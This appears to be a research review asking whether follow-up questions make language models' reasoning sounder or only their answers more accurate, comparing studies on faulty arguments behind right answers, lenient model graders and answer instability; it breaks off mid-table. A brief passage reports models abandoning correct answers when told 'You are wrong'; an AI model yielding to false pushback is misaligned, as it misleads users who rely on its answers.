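# Does asking a language model follow-up questions make its reasoning sounder, or only its answers more accurate?

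## What it means to question a model once or repeatedly, and to reason soundly

A large language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text to write, translate or summarize language. Researchers usually test such a model by asking it a question once and comparing its final answer with an answer key. Users often follow up by asking the model to check its work, explain a step, defend a conclusion or try again. These requests can change the answer, the reasoning behind it, both or neither, and a test that scores only answers does not measure changes in the reasoning.

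A language model can give a correct answer without a sound argument for it. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a collection of solutions to physics problems in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions. The problem was to say which parameters in a mathematical model of a violin change when the player clips a mute, a small weight, to the bridge, and whether the last quantity in the group μ, a₂, f₂ moves up or down. That quantity, f₂, is a resonance frequency. A leading language model answered "down", which is correct because the added mass lowers the frequency. But its argument concerned a₂, an amplitude, and gave no reason for the frequency to fall, so the model "essentially got lucky", as Yeadon and colleagues put it.

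Yeadon and colleagues did not ask the model a follow-up question, so this one is hypothetical. Suppose a user asks, "Why does f₂ in particular go down?" If the model now points to the added mass, it keeps its answer and gives a proper argument for it. If it repeats the point about amplitude, the user learns that the answer has no support. It might also change its correct answer to "up". The score on the original question is the same in all three cases.

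A reasoning trace is the text of intermediate steps that a model writes before or with its answer, and a reasoning model is one trained to write a long trace before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference this training makes with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without the training answered "sugar cube" and then gave each line of the riddle a strained reading to fit that answer. A reasoning model worked through the clues, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean. Both models answered a single-shot question, meaning one prompt and one reply with no further turn. A question is still single-shot if the model writes pages of reasoning before it replies. A follow-up is any later message in the same exchange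 that asks the model to revise, explain, defend or extend its reply.

### Sound arguments, error-free traces and faithfulness

Accuracy is the share of problems on which the final answer is correct. Most evaluations of reasoning measure only accuracy, as McGinness and Baumgartner (2025) complain in *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls*, although a model can know enough to guess a right answer without reasoning. On the up-or-down part of the violin question, a random guess would be right half the time.

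In logic, a deductive argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and it is sound if it is valid and its premises are true, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*. The violin argument is invalid because, even if the amplitude does fall, that implies nothing about the frequency. For a language model's written reasoning, it makes sense to also require that the steps be on the page. A sound argument here is written reasoning in which every step the conclusion depends on is present, is true, and follows from what came before.

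An error-free trace has no false steps, including steps on which the conclusion does not depend. In that respect, being error-free is a stricter standard than soundness. Yeadon and colleagues describe a model that misstated the phase of a transmitted wave in a problem that asked only for the wave's amplitude, so the error lay outside the argument for the answer. The standard is looser than soundness in another respect, because an error-free trace can omit a step that the argument needs. "The mute adds mass to the bridge, so f₂ goes down" contains nothing false, but it leaves out the link between mass and frequency, and a demanding reader would call the argument incomplete.

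The number of right answers counted as having unsound reasoning depends heavily on the standard used. Among 237 solutions, Yeadon and colleagues found 24 that reached the right answer but contained an error, and they judged that only two of those 24 lacked a valid argument for the answer. Some of the others are hard to classify. In one, a model put the same wrong factor into two parts of a calculation, where it squared to one and so did not affect the result. Yeadon and colleagues class the conclusion as robust to this error, but by the definition above the argument is unsound because the derivation relies on a false step.

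The grader is the person or system that makes these judgments, and graders follow different rules. Yeadon and colleagues count a false statement as an error even if the model later corrects it, but they don't count a gap in the derivation. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) treats skipped steps and random guessing as flaws. *Reject Only Critical Tokens* (2025) goes further and fails a solution for correct but unnecessary steps. *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2025) requires every step to follow logically, contribute to a later step, and apply only one rule of inference. A careful but long-winded solution could pass Yeadon and colleagues' test and fail the last two. So studies may mean different things by "sound", and a follow-up that asks for more detail could raise a model's score under a rule against gaps but lower it under a rule against unnecessary steps.

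Graders also agree less about arguments than about answers. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of human annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% of the time on whether the solution contained an error, but they named the same first false step only 43% of the time.

Faithfulness is separate from soundness. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) call a trace faithful when it reflects the information the model relied on to reach its answer, and note that a faithful trace can still be incorrect. If the model did reach "down" by way of the amplitude, its violin trace is faithful but unsound. If it recalled the answer from its training text and made up the amplitude argument afterwards, the trace is both unfaithful and unsound. If it had recalled the answer and then written out the correct argument about added mass, the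 argument would be sound but the trace unfaithful. Even a close reading of the trace cannot show whether it is faithful. Nwadike and colleagues suggest testing for faithfulness by altering a step that should matter and checking whether the answer changes.

Researchers use "faithfulness" in different senses. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, found that it most often means logical consistency with the question and the earlier steps, which is close to soundness, and at other times an accurate picture of the model's internal process. McGinness and Baumgartner use it to mean that a model followed the proof strategy it was told to follow. Here it always means that the written reasoning matches how the model reached its answer.

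### Kinds of follow-up

A neutral follow-up, such as "Think again," "Are you sure?" or a request to explain each step, adds no information about the problem. Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, sent models messages such as "Elaborate on each step with more detail" and "This solution can be better. Improve it." The second message adds nothing about the mathematics but implies that the solution falls short, so it is neutral in content but not in tone. Neutral follow-ups also give the model another attempt, which may succeed by luck. Researchers usually check for this with a resampling baseline, in which they ask the model the same question several times, each time in a new conversation and without follow-ups, to see what extra attempts achieve by themselves.

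An informative follow-up gives the model a hint, a verdict on a step or a correction, such as "f₂ is a frequency, not an amplitude" in the violin problem. If the model then produces a sound argument, part of the credit belongs to the person who spotted the mistake. The model still has to use the correction, and it may not. *In-Place Feedback* (2025), a study of corrections over many turns, found that models in long exchanges reliably kept what they already had right but struggled to take in new feedback.

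Other follow-ups challenge a reply. A probing message asks the model to defend a particular point without claiming it is wrong, as with the question about f₂. A disputing message tells the model that it is mistaken, and may push a different answer. The messages in *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) present a wrong option on a multiple-choice question, as fact in some versions and as a guess in others, and then ask the model to keep or change its answer. Some of the material includes a false rationale, written under instructions to make it as persuasive as possible.

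These categories sometimes overlap. "Are you sure?" can work as a mild dispute even though it carries no information about the problem, and a message that names a wrong option adds misleading information. *Not One Belief* (2026) addresses this by holding the first question and answer fixed and varying only the next message. One version challenges the answer without offering a replacement, and another repeats the model's own answer and calls it correct. This design lets researchers begin to separate the effect of being challenged from that of seeing a rival answer.

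A user can also give the task in pieces, mentioning the mute in one message, the group of parameters in the next, and the question about direction last. These later messages complete the problem, whereas other follow-ups come after the model has replied to the whole problem. The model may guess in an early reply what the user will want, and then have to abandon the guess as the details arrive.

Results for one kind of follow-up are therefore weak evidence about another. If an experiment challenges only correct answers, accuracy can fall but not rise, because there are no wrong answers to fix. If the follow-ups contain hints, the results depend on the hints as well as the model. When the task is given in pieces, a poor result may come from answering too early rather than from poor reasoning about a complete problem. Even neutral follow-ups can have different effects. On 50 difficult mathematics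 problems, Javaji and colleagues found that the small model Llama-3.1-8B reached an accuracy of about 82% after twelve turns when each follow-up asked it to elaborate, and about 34% when each asked it to improve the solution. Each new turn showed the model only its last output and the instruction, without the original problem, so neither figure describes an ordinary conversation.

### Counting answers and arguments separately

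A model can reach the right answer through unsound reasoning, for example when two arithmetic errors cancel. It can also derive a result correctly and still give a wrong answer, because it rounds badly or copies down the wrong option. These examples come from *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (Shukla, Mishra and colleagues, 2026).

A sound argument, in the logician's sense, cannot have a false conclusion. In the second case, then, the argument is sound as far as it goes, and the error occurs between the argument and the reported answer. An incorrect answer key can also make a sound argument appear to end in a wrong answer. Of 99 questions that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was wrong or physically defective.

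The numbers in the following table are invented. They describe 100 problems, first after a single-shot question and then after follow-ups.

| | Sound argument | Unsound argument | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 45, then 50 | 15, then 20 | 60, then 70 |
| Wrong answer | 2, then 2 | 38, then 28 | 40, then 30 |

Accuracy rises from 60% to 70%. The soundness rate, which is the share of all problems with a right answer and a sound argument for it, rises from 45% to 50%. The two slips do not count toward it. Soundness among right answers is the soundness rate divided by accuracy, and it falls from 45/60, or 75%, to 50/70, or about 71%. After follow-ups, the model has more sound solutions, but a right answer picked at random is slightly less likely to have a sound argument behind it.

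When accuracy rises, the share of right answers with sound reasoning falls if the net gain in sound solutions, divided by the net gain in right answers, is smaller than the share the model started with. Here the ratio of gains is 5/10 and the starting share is 45/60. The model would have needed seven or eight more sound solutions, instead of five, to keep that share about the same. Follow-ups can also improve soundness without changing accuracy. If they had left accuracy at 60% and raised the number of sound solutions from 45 to 55, a test that checked only answers would have shown no effect.

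Totals also don't show what happened to individual problems. The change in the table could mean that ten wrong answers became right, five with sound arguments and five without, while every other solution stayed the same. In that case, the follow-ups repaired no faulty argument behind a right answer. But the totals would be the same if the follow-ups repaired ten such arguments, made five sound arguments behind right answers faulty, and turned ten wrong answers into right ones with faulty arguments. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to grade the solution to each problem before and after the follow-ups and report how many moved from each cell to another.

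Few studies score answers and reasoning separately at every turn. Javaji and colleagues do, using another language model as grader, but they rate reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10. A higher average might come from many slightly better arguments or from a few that became fully sound, so it does not show how often the reasoning is sound.

It is not yet known whether follow-up questions make a model's reasoning sounder. If they do, the reasoning may improve even among answers that were already correct, or only because more answers become correct. It is harder to determine what an improvement shows about the model's original score, when it was questioned only once. The model may have been able to give the better argument the first time but left it out, or it may have improved because it had a second attempt or because the questioner gave it hints.

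## How often right single-shot answers rest on faulty reasoning

Published estimates of how often a right single-shot answer rests on faulty reasoning range from about 1% to 44%. Some of the spread reflects real differences between models, but much of it comes from differences in what graders counted as a fault and which solutions they included.

### Errors in physics solutions

The lowest estimate comes from the collection that contains the violin problem. Yeadon and colleagues chose its questions to make lucky guesses unlikely, leaving out multiple-choice questions and those that only required recalling a fact. They had three leading models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, solve each of the remaining 79 problems in numbered steps. Of the 237 solutions, 154 reached the right answer, and 24 of those (about 16%) contained at least one false statement.

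In most of the 24, the error did not affect the answer. Eight were errors that the model made while exploring an idea or later corrected. In one of these, the model misstated the rank of a matrix, then calculated it correctly several steps later and used the correct value from there. Seven errors were in side remarks the question didn't ask for, and another seven were slips in arithmetic or algebra that didn't change the result.

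In the remaining two solutions, the argument for the answer failed. One is the violin solution. The other was for a problem from the physics of extra dimensions, which asked how many of a set of eigenvalues lie below 14. The model wrongly argued that the non-zero eigenvalues come in identical pairs. The two that mattered are about 11.79 and 11.85, but the count was still right because both are below 14.

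By this count, only 2 of 154 right answers, or 1.3%, lacked a valid argument. A strict standard of soundness would also count the seven harmless slips, for a total of up to 9 of 154, or about 6%. If the solutions had no other faults, at least 61% of all problems would then have sound solutions, compared with the 65% that were answered correctly. There may be other faults, since the labels don't cover missing steps. Yeadon and colleagues could also see the correct answers when they prepared the labels, and they acknowledge that this could have made subtle errors behind right answers easier to miss.

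### Right answers by shortcut

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for a different kind of fault, in which a model replaces the essential step of the reasoning a problem is meant to test with a shortcut, such as a numerical search, a guess from a few cases or a formula recalled from memory. A method counts as a shortcut only if it bypasses the skill being tested and also fails to establish the answer independently. Differing from the reference solution isn't enough.

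In one example from Ren and colleagues, a problem asked for the identity of a thallium salt. The model recalled thallium sulfate and checked that thallium makes up 81% of its mass, as the problem required. It never calculated the percentages for the carbonate (87%) and the nitrate (77%), which would have ruled them out. In a similar problem, another model first turned the data into an equation for the unknown metal, then tried iron and used the equation to exclude the alternatives. Ren and colleagues accept that solution, although it also involved testing a candidate.

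To measure how common shortcuts are, they asked experts with PhDs to label 300 solutions in mathematics, physics and chemistry by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The experts found shortcuts in 35% of them. But an automatic auditor had already flagged 107 of the 300, far more than in an ordinary sample, because the researchers wanted enough shortcuts to study. They corrected for this with the formula

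estimated rate = (share of flags that experts confirmed × *p*) + (share of unflagged solutions in which experts found a shortcut × (1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the share of all solutions that the auditor flags. In physics, experts confirmed 54% of the flags and found shortcuts in 17% of the unflagged solutions. The auditor flags about 13% of physics solutions in general, so the estimate is 0.54 × 0.13 + 0.17 × 0.87, or about 22%. Applying the formula to each model and subject separately, Ren and colleagues arrive at roughly 37% in mathematics, 22% in physics and 38% in chemistry.

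About two thirds of the physics estimate comes from the second term, the shortcuts the auditor missed. Only one expert labelled each solution, so if the experts tended to be even modestly strict, the estimate would be considerably higher.

### Why the two counts differ

The corrected rates cover all solutions, including those with wrong answers, so they don't show how often a right answer rests on a shortcut. To estimate that, Ren and colleagues had a panel of up to three language models vote on 3,528 solutions by eleven models. The panel flagged shortcuts in 8% of the right answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro and 44% of those by GPT-4.1, an older model. The rates for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the other two models in the physics collection, were about 21%.

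Right answers in physics also rest on shortcuts less often than those in the other subjects. When the panel graded hard physics problems solved by the same three models that the experts had assessed, it flagged only about 5% of right answers. Many of the physics shortcuts were formulas that the model asserted without deriving, and these were usually wrong. The two studies' results for right answers in physics are therefore much closer than their headline figures, though the studies could still be flagging different solutions.

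This is because a solution can fail one standard and pass the other. A numerical search can count as a shortcut even if it contains no false statements, and a proper derivation can contain a mistake without taking a shortcut. Ren and colleagues tested this by running an automatic step checker on 226 solutions with right answers. It found no error in 15% of the solutions with shortcuts and found errors in 53% of those without. The thallium solution might pass under the physics collection's rules, which don't count an unsupported but plausible claim as an error.

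Under this report's definition, the thallium argument is unsound because it omits the step that excludes the other salts. But some shortcuts are sound. One problem asked for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root to find their approximate size, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied runs of six until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it avoids the number theory they expected. However, a whole number has only one prime factorization, so the match proves the answer if the primality tests were correct. The shortcut rate therefore partly measures how often models avoid the intended method, which may matter to someone testing that skill but doesn't make an argument unsound.

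The rate also depends on the problems and prompts. The physics prompt included an instruction to be thorough and explicit at each step, which makes unexplained leaps less likely. Ren and colleagues asked more neutrally for step-by-step reasoning. The answers in some of their benchmarks are whole numbers or compounds, which are easier to guess and check than formulas. The researchers found shortcuts in 2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28% for competition problems and 37% for Humanity's Last Exam.

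Their automatic panel is also imprecise. On solutions that experts had labelled, it caught 61% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the solutions without one. Ren and colleagues treat the shortcut rates it reports as lower bounds because it missed 40 shortcuts and wrongly flagged only 32 solutions. But that sample had an unusually high share of shortcuts. Where shortcuts are rarer, the panel has fewer to miss and more clean solutions to flag by mistake, so the true rate for the strongest models could be higher or lower than the reported one.

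Ren and colleagues also added instructions to the first prompt that discouraged shortcuts and let the model decline problems it could not solve rigorously. Under the strictest version, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3% and the models declined 22.5% of the problems. The share of problems with a right answer and no shortcut fell from 34.7% to 31.3%. That share should have risen if the models had been able to produce proper derivations but had taken shortcuts instead. It did rise on competition mathematics, from about 52% to 56% under one version of the instructions. So asking for a proper argument sometimes produces one on problems within a model's reach, but on the hardest problems it mostly leads the model to decline.

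### Question formats and irrelevant material

Some question formats can make it easy to reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, gave five models the same 600 problems in short-answer, multiple-choice and true-or-false form. Half were school arithmetic and half were short deductive puzzles with two irrelevant facts added. Human graders accepted the reasoning only if every step was correct. For short-answer questions, the researchers set the reasoning score equal to the answer score, so the two scores could differ only in the other two formats.

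They report totals for correct answers and for correct reasoning, so we can calculate the minimum number of right answers that rest on faulty reasoning. If a model answers 97% of problems correctly but reasons correctly on only 68%, at least 29% of the problems have a right answer with faulty reasoning. The number is higher if some of the correct reasoning led to wrong answers. The table gives a few of the results, with the minimum as a share of right answers.

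| Model and problems | Format and correct choice | Accuracy | Correct reasoning | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | True or false: "false" | 97% | 94% | At least 3% |
| GPT-3.5, arithmetic | True or false: "false" | 97% | 79% | At least 18% |
| GPT-4o, puzzles | True or false: "false" | 97% | 68% | At least 30% |
| GPT-4o, puzzles | Multiple choice: "something else" | 84% | 42% | At least 50% |
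| Gemma 7B, puzzles | True or false: "true" | 99% | 31% | At least 69% |

These are some of the largest gaps, apart from the first row, and they have fairly simple explanations. A model can reject a false answer by getting any other answer, even a wrong one. When the right choice is "something else", a model that makes a mistake may get a result that isn't among the options and so choose correctly. Gemma, a small model, seems to have favoured "true" regardless of the problem. On the arithmetic questions, it was right 98% of the time when "true" was correct and 10% of the time when "false" was.

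The format can also hide good reasoning. On arithmetic questions where the correct option was always "something else", GPT-3.5 reasoned correctly 80% of the time but chose that option only 17% of the time. Song and colleagues ran these tests in late 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models, but the format can still reward mistakes in the same ways.

Irrelevant material in the problem has a different effect. For *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) wrote 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems and made a second version of each with a red herring, a short passage that looks relevant but has no bearing on the solution. Thirty-eight models answered every version five times. In the versions that asked for an explanation, the red herring reduced accuracy from 62% to 49% and the share of responses with correct reasoning from 58% to 46%. Another language model judged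 whether the reasoning matched a worked solution.

Accuracy and correct reasoning fell by similar amounts, so the red herring seems mainly to have led models through wrong reasoning to wrong answers, and there is little sign that it left many right answers with faulty arguments. Without the red herring, the gap between accuracy and correct reasoning was about 4 percentage points, or 7% of right answers. Even that gap may reflect missing explanations rather than bad arguments, because Akimitsu scored a missing explanation as incorrect reasoning, and about 7% of responses had no explanation. But these are averages, so right answers with faulty reasoning could be more common than the gap suggests if some correct reasoning led to wrong answers.

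Asking for an explanation in the prompt raised accuracy by about 6 points, with or without the red herring. When a model's answer improves after a follow-up asks it to explain its steps, a similar request in the first prompt might have had the same effect.

### Checking proofs by program

Reading thousands of explanations by hand is slow, so earlier researchers looked for problems simple enough for a program to check the proofs. In 2023, Saparov and He published PrOntoQA, which generates small logic problems. Each problem gives a list of facts and rules and asks whether a statement is true or false. For example, "Sally is a lepidopteran" and "lepidopterans are not hot" imply that Sally is not hot. McGinness and Baumgartner explain in *Steamroller Problems* (2024) that the user can choose the number of inferences, add irrelevant statements, and use rules that are false in the real world, so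 that general knowledge doesn't help. Newly generated problems also can't have appeared in a model's training text.

Saparov and He tested GPT-3 and found only a weak correlation between right answers and perfect proofs. The correlation was much stronger for looser kinds of proof, including proofs that skipped steps. The program that graded the proofs could parse only a simple grammar and marked anything else incorrect.

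McGinness and Baumgartner used software that could handle more varied English. It converted each sentence of a response into a standard form and checked whether the response included every step of the required proof. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro in December 2023 on problems with false rules and irrelevant statements. The correlation between giving all the correct reasoning and giving the right answer was below 0.3 in every case and close to 0 in half. In their later study, they found weak to medium positive correlations for three models available in August 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B.

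A correlation near zero means that a complete proof was hardly a better sign of a right answer than an incomplete one. It does not measure what share of right answers had faulty reasoning. The program checked for required steps, so a response could pass with an extra false statement or fail for omitting something obvious. The correlations also come from prompts that taught the models a particular proof strategy. GPT-4 was right at least 94% of the time with these prompts, so there was little variation in correctness for the reasoning to correlate with. Under one strategy, GPT-4's right answers included 98% of the required facts on average, and its twelve wrong answers included 97%. For Gemini Pro, which made more mistakes, the figures under another strategy were 82% and 58%.

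McGinness and Baumgartner's most lasting result may be that newer models gave much longer answers to the same plain question. In December 2023, GPT-4 used an average of 1.8 tokens (words or pieces of words) and Gemini Pro used 3, which is enough for "True" or "False" and little else. In August 2024, GPT-4o used about 300 tokens, Claude 3 Opus 316 and Llama 88. McGinness and Baumgartner concluded that developers had trained the newer models to reason step by step without being asked, or had added hidden instructions to do so. The older GPT-4 did about as well as the newer models when the prompt asked it to reason and gave an example, so they described progress over those nine months as stalled.

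In 2023, GPT-4 often answered a plain single-shot question without giving any argument to grade, so a follow-up such as "explain each step" would have produced its first written reasoning. Later models usually give an argument in their first reply, and reasoning models write a long trace before it, so the same follow-up now produces a second account. An improvement in an experiment from 2023 may therefore show only that writing out some reasoning is better than writing none.

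### How far graders can be trusted

All these rates depend on someone or something judging the reasoning. In the pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, six human annotators read 18 solutions and agreed on the first false step only 43% of the time, or 64% if naming a neighbouring step counts as agreement. They disagreed most over how to treat ideas that a model tries out and drops.

For the main study, physicists labelled 174 of the solutions, and two language models produced a separate set of labels by debating each solution. For 21% of the solutions that both sets covered, they disagreed about whether there was an error. This disagreement rate is higher than the 16% of right answers in which the final labels show an error. The lead author had to settle the labels for 16 of the 24 flawed solutions with right answers, so the count of 24 is uncertain.

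Yeadon and colleagues then tested eight other models as graders. Without the correct answer, the graders caught on average about 52% of the 24 flawed solutions that had right answers. Giving them the correct answer raised their balanced accuracy, which averages the share of flawed solutions caught and the share of clean solutions passed, from 0.64 to 0.80. But they got better at catching errors only when the solution's answer was wrong. For the 24 with right answers, the share caught fell to about 44%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

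A rule that ignores the reasoning and flags every wrong answer while passing every right one would score even better. It would catch 83 of the 107 flawed solutions and pass all 130 clean ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.89. But it would miss all 24 flawed solutions that reached the right answer.

In a further experiment, the researchers gave seven of the graders false answers. When a solution's wrong answer was presented as correct, the graders flagged 66 percentage points fewer of these solutions than when they had the true answer, and 39 points fewer than when they had no answer. In more than half of the cases where a grader had earlier identified the exact first error, it now passed the solution. Giving the graders a false answer that contradicted an error-free solution raised flagging by 58 points. In most of the newly flagged cases, the grader reported an error in a reasoning step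 rather than in the conclusion.

Graders can also change their verdicts just because someone asks again. To control for this, Yeadon and colleagues showed the graders their earlier verdicts and either revealed the correct answer or only invited them to reconsider, which is a neutral follow-up put to a grader instead of a solver. On clean solutions, revealing the answer led graders to withdraw mistaken flags 41 points more often than the plain invitation did. On flawed solutions with right answers, revealing the answer led them to withdraw correct flags 19 points more often. Yeadon and colleagues do not report how often the plain invitation changed a verdict, only how it compared with revealing the answer.

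Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) examined this weakness in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* by altering mathematics problems with correct solutions. They removed a premise from the problem, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step, or replaced the argument with a circular one, while keeping the final answer the same. They asked nine reasoning models to grade the solutions from 0 to 3. Leading models gave full marks to between 17% and 48% of the flawed solutions, and o1, an early reasoning model, did so for about 75%. All nine could solve at least 94.7% of the problems themselves, and they rarely gave full marks when the final answer was also wrong.

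In one problem, a collection of 60 toy vehicles has twice as many cars as trucks. The circular solution gives 20 trucks as the answer, citing a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" instead of deriving the number. GPT-6 Astra gave this solution full marks and, in its explanation, credited the student with reasoning equivalent to the equation *t* + 2*t* = 60, which does not appear in the solution.

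Sun and colleagues also showed that four smaller models accepted flawed solutions partly because the final answers were right. They took solutions the models had accepted and increased the final answer by one, without changing the reasoning. This reversed 50% to 87% of the verdicts, depending on the model.

People did better than the models overall. In a test on the easier problems, 195 participants solved 81% correctly and caught 75% of the planted flaws. But they did little better than chance when a step was missing, and all the models did poorly on these cases too. Planted flaws may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, so these percentages may not hold for ordinary solutions.

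### What grading errors do to a reported gain

A simple model shows how such a grader would distort a study of follow-ups. Suppose the grader rejects every wrong answer. Among right answers, it accepts a share *s* of those with sound arguments and a share *f* of those with unsound ones. If accuracy is *A* and the true soundness rate is *S*, the reported soundness rate is

*R* = *sS* + *f*(*A* − *S*).

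If follow-ups raise accuracy by 10 percentage points, but all the new right answers have unsound arguments, the true soundness rate stays the same while the reported rate rises by 10*f* points. With *f* between 0.17 and 0.48, the range for the leading models on planted flaws, the study would report a false gain of about 2 to 5 points.

If the follow-ups instead repair unsound arguments behind right answers on 10% of the problems and don't change accuracy, the reported gain is 10(*s* − *f*) points. With *s* at 0.95, that is about 8 points for the best of these graders and 5 for the worst. The same leniency can therefore produce an apparent gain in soundness when only the answers have improved, and understate the gain when only the reasoning has.

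This assumes that the follow-up doesn't change *f*, but it may. A request to elaborate produces longer, more polished text, and the toy vehicle example suggests that impressive wording can be mistaken for an argument. Giving the grader the reference solution, as in the twelve-turn experiment by Javaji and colleagues, adds another risk.

Follow-ups may also have little room to improve soundness. If between 2 and 9 of 154 right answers are unsound, as in the physics collection, repairing all of them would raise soundness among right answers by only 1 to 6 percentage points. Disagreement between graders could easily be larger than that. An experiment would be more likely to detect repairs if it used problems that lend themselves to shortcuts, or started with right answers whose arguments experts had already found faulty.

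A reported gain in soundness is more convincing if the graders did not have the answer key and did not know which reply came first. It also helps to report separately on the problems that the model answered correctly both times. A right answer may still make the graders too lenient on these problems, but both replies are right, so correctness alone cannot explain a difference between them.

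## Follow-ups that add no information

Most experiments with neutral follow-ups score only the answers. Javaji and colleagues also scored the reasoning in a twelve-turn experiment, and both scores rose. In other experiments, asking a model to think again lowered its accuracy. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the models' initial accuracy varied widely and they often had little room to reason in their replies.

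### Twelve turns on hard mathematics problems

Javaji and colleagues gave four models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B) 50 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics problems. All 50 had a difficulty rating above 7 out of 10. At the first turn, the model received a problem and instructions to reason step by step and box its final answer. At each of the next eleven turns, a program pasted the model's last output into a new prompt and added an instruction. Each run used the same one of five instructions throughout: improve the solution, make it better, refine it, elaborate on each step, or provide an alternative method.

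The first three may not have implied that the solution fell short. The paper's main text has "This solution can be better", but its list of exact prompts has "This solution is good", so it is unclear what tone the models were responding to.

Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then graded all twelve outputs from a run together, using the correct answer and a worked solution. It marked each final answer right or wrong. It also rated the rigor, validity and coherence of the reasoning from 1 to 10, and was instructed to do this independently of the answer.

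Llama's accuracy rose from 6.9% at the first turn to 40.5% at the twelfth, and its average reasoning score rose from 1.34 to 3.72. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 32.4% to 45.2%. For the other three models, Javaji and colleagues plot the reasoning scores but don't state the numbers.

These figures appear to be averages over the five instructions, which had very different effects. After eleven requests to elaborate, accuracy was 82% for Llama, 76% for Claude and 74% for GPT-OSS-20B. Requests for an alternative method often left accuracy below 20%. Javaji and colleagues suggest that a model asked to explain more expands its reasoning until it finds a correct path. The missing problem statement may also matter. A written solution often contains enough of the problem for a model to check and extend the steps, but the model needs the problem itself to start again by another method.

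In one run, the answer and the reasoning score moved in different directions. The problem reduces to linking every pair of numbers from 1 to *n* whose sum is a perfect square, and finding for which *n* the links join all the numbers into one network. When *n* is 13, the numbers 2, 7 and 9 link only to each other. Adding 14 connects them to the rest, because 14 + 2 = 16 and 14 + 11 = 25, so the answer is *n* ≥ 14.

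Claude Sonnet 4 was repeatedly told to improve its solution. Its first answer was *n* ≥ 15. At turn three it found the links through 14 and corrected its answer. At turn seven it went back to *n* ≥ 15, on the grounds that the network for 14 was disconnected, and it kept that answer from then on. Gemini rated the logic 7 for the wrong solution at turn two, 6 for the first correct solution and 4 for the last correct one. A sound argument can't have a false conclusion, so a score of 7 does not mean that an argument is sound.

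### How far the twelve-turn result can be trusted

More right answers could explain most of the rise in Llama's reasoning score, but not all of it. The average score at the first turn was 1.34. If every wrong answer got the lowest possible score, 1, the right answers must have averaged about 5.9. With those same scores and an accuracy of 40.5%, the overall average would be about 3.0. It would be lower if wrong answers had averaged more than 1 at the first turn, because right answers would then have averaged less than 5.9. The actual average rose to 3.72, so at least 0.7 of the 2.4-point rise must come from higher scores for right answers, wrong answers or both.

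This is some evidence that the reasoning improved by more than the accuracy alone would suggest. But it isn't evidence that the follow-ups repaired faulty arguments behind right answers, because only 6.9% of Llama's first solutions, or about 17 of 250, were correct.

The way Gemini graded the outputs may also have biased the scores. It had the expected answer, and both Yeadon and colleagues and Sun and colleagues found that language models tend to overlook faults in reasoning that leads to the expected answer. Gemini also received the twelve outputs in order, which may have led it to grade later ones more highly. Javaji and colleagues report no human check of its grades.

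Llama's results are another reason to want such a check. At the twelfth turn of the runs that asked for elaboration, only about 1% of the two- and three-word phrases in its output were new. Yet Javaji and colleagues report that most newly correct solutions appeared between turns eight and twelve. A wrong answer can become right when a single number changes, but a climb to 82% accuracy, above Claude's, is surprising for a small model whose text barely changed. Comparing the boxed answers with a program would have shown whether the answers had changed or only the grades.

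Unit tests checked the results of the coding tasks in the same experiment, and the pattern there was the opposite. Claude Sonnet 4 passed 90% of tasks at the first turn under one instruction, but the stronger models' pass rates often fell to nearly zero by turn four. This doesn't prove that the mathematics grades were wrong, because a program has to meet the exact requirements of its task, and the models could no longer see those requirements after the first turn. For the same reason, the results could be quite different in an ordinary conversation, where the model can still see the original request.

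Javaji and colleagues also report that Llama had solved 46 of the 50 problems by turn twelve. This cumulative coverage counts a problem as solved if the answer was right at any turn, even if the model later abandoned it. A user without an answer key would not know which turn to trust. Coverage also grows with the number of attempts, so it needs a resampling baseline, which the study lacks. Luck over repeated attempts is a weaker explanation for the 40.5%, because that is the accuracy at a single turn. If Llama had answered afresh twelve times, its twelfth answer would have been no more accurate on average than its first.

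### When asking again lowers accuracy

*Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) kept the problem in the conversation and scored only accuracy. It tested two models on nearly 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MathQA, a set of mathematics word problems. After answering each question, the model received the same message nine times. The message was "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong", the last of which is false whenever the model's answer is right.

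| Model | Follow-up | Accuracy at first turn | Lowest later accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | "Think again" | 30.3% | 24.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | "Are you sure?" | 31.6% | 26.8% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | "You are wrong" | 31.5% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | "Think again" | 40.7% | 30.1% |
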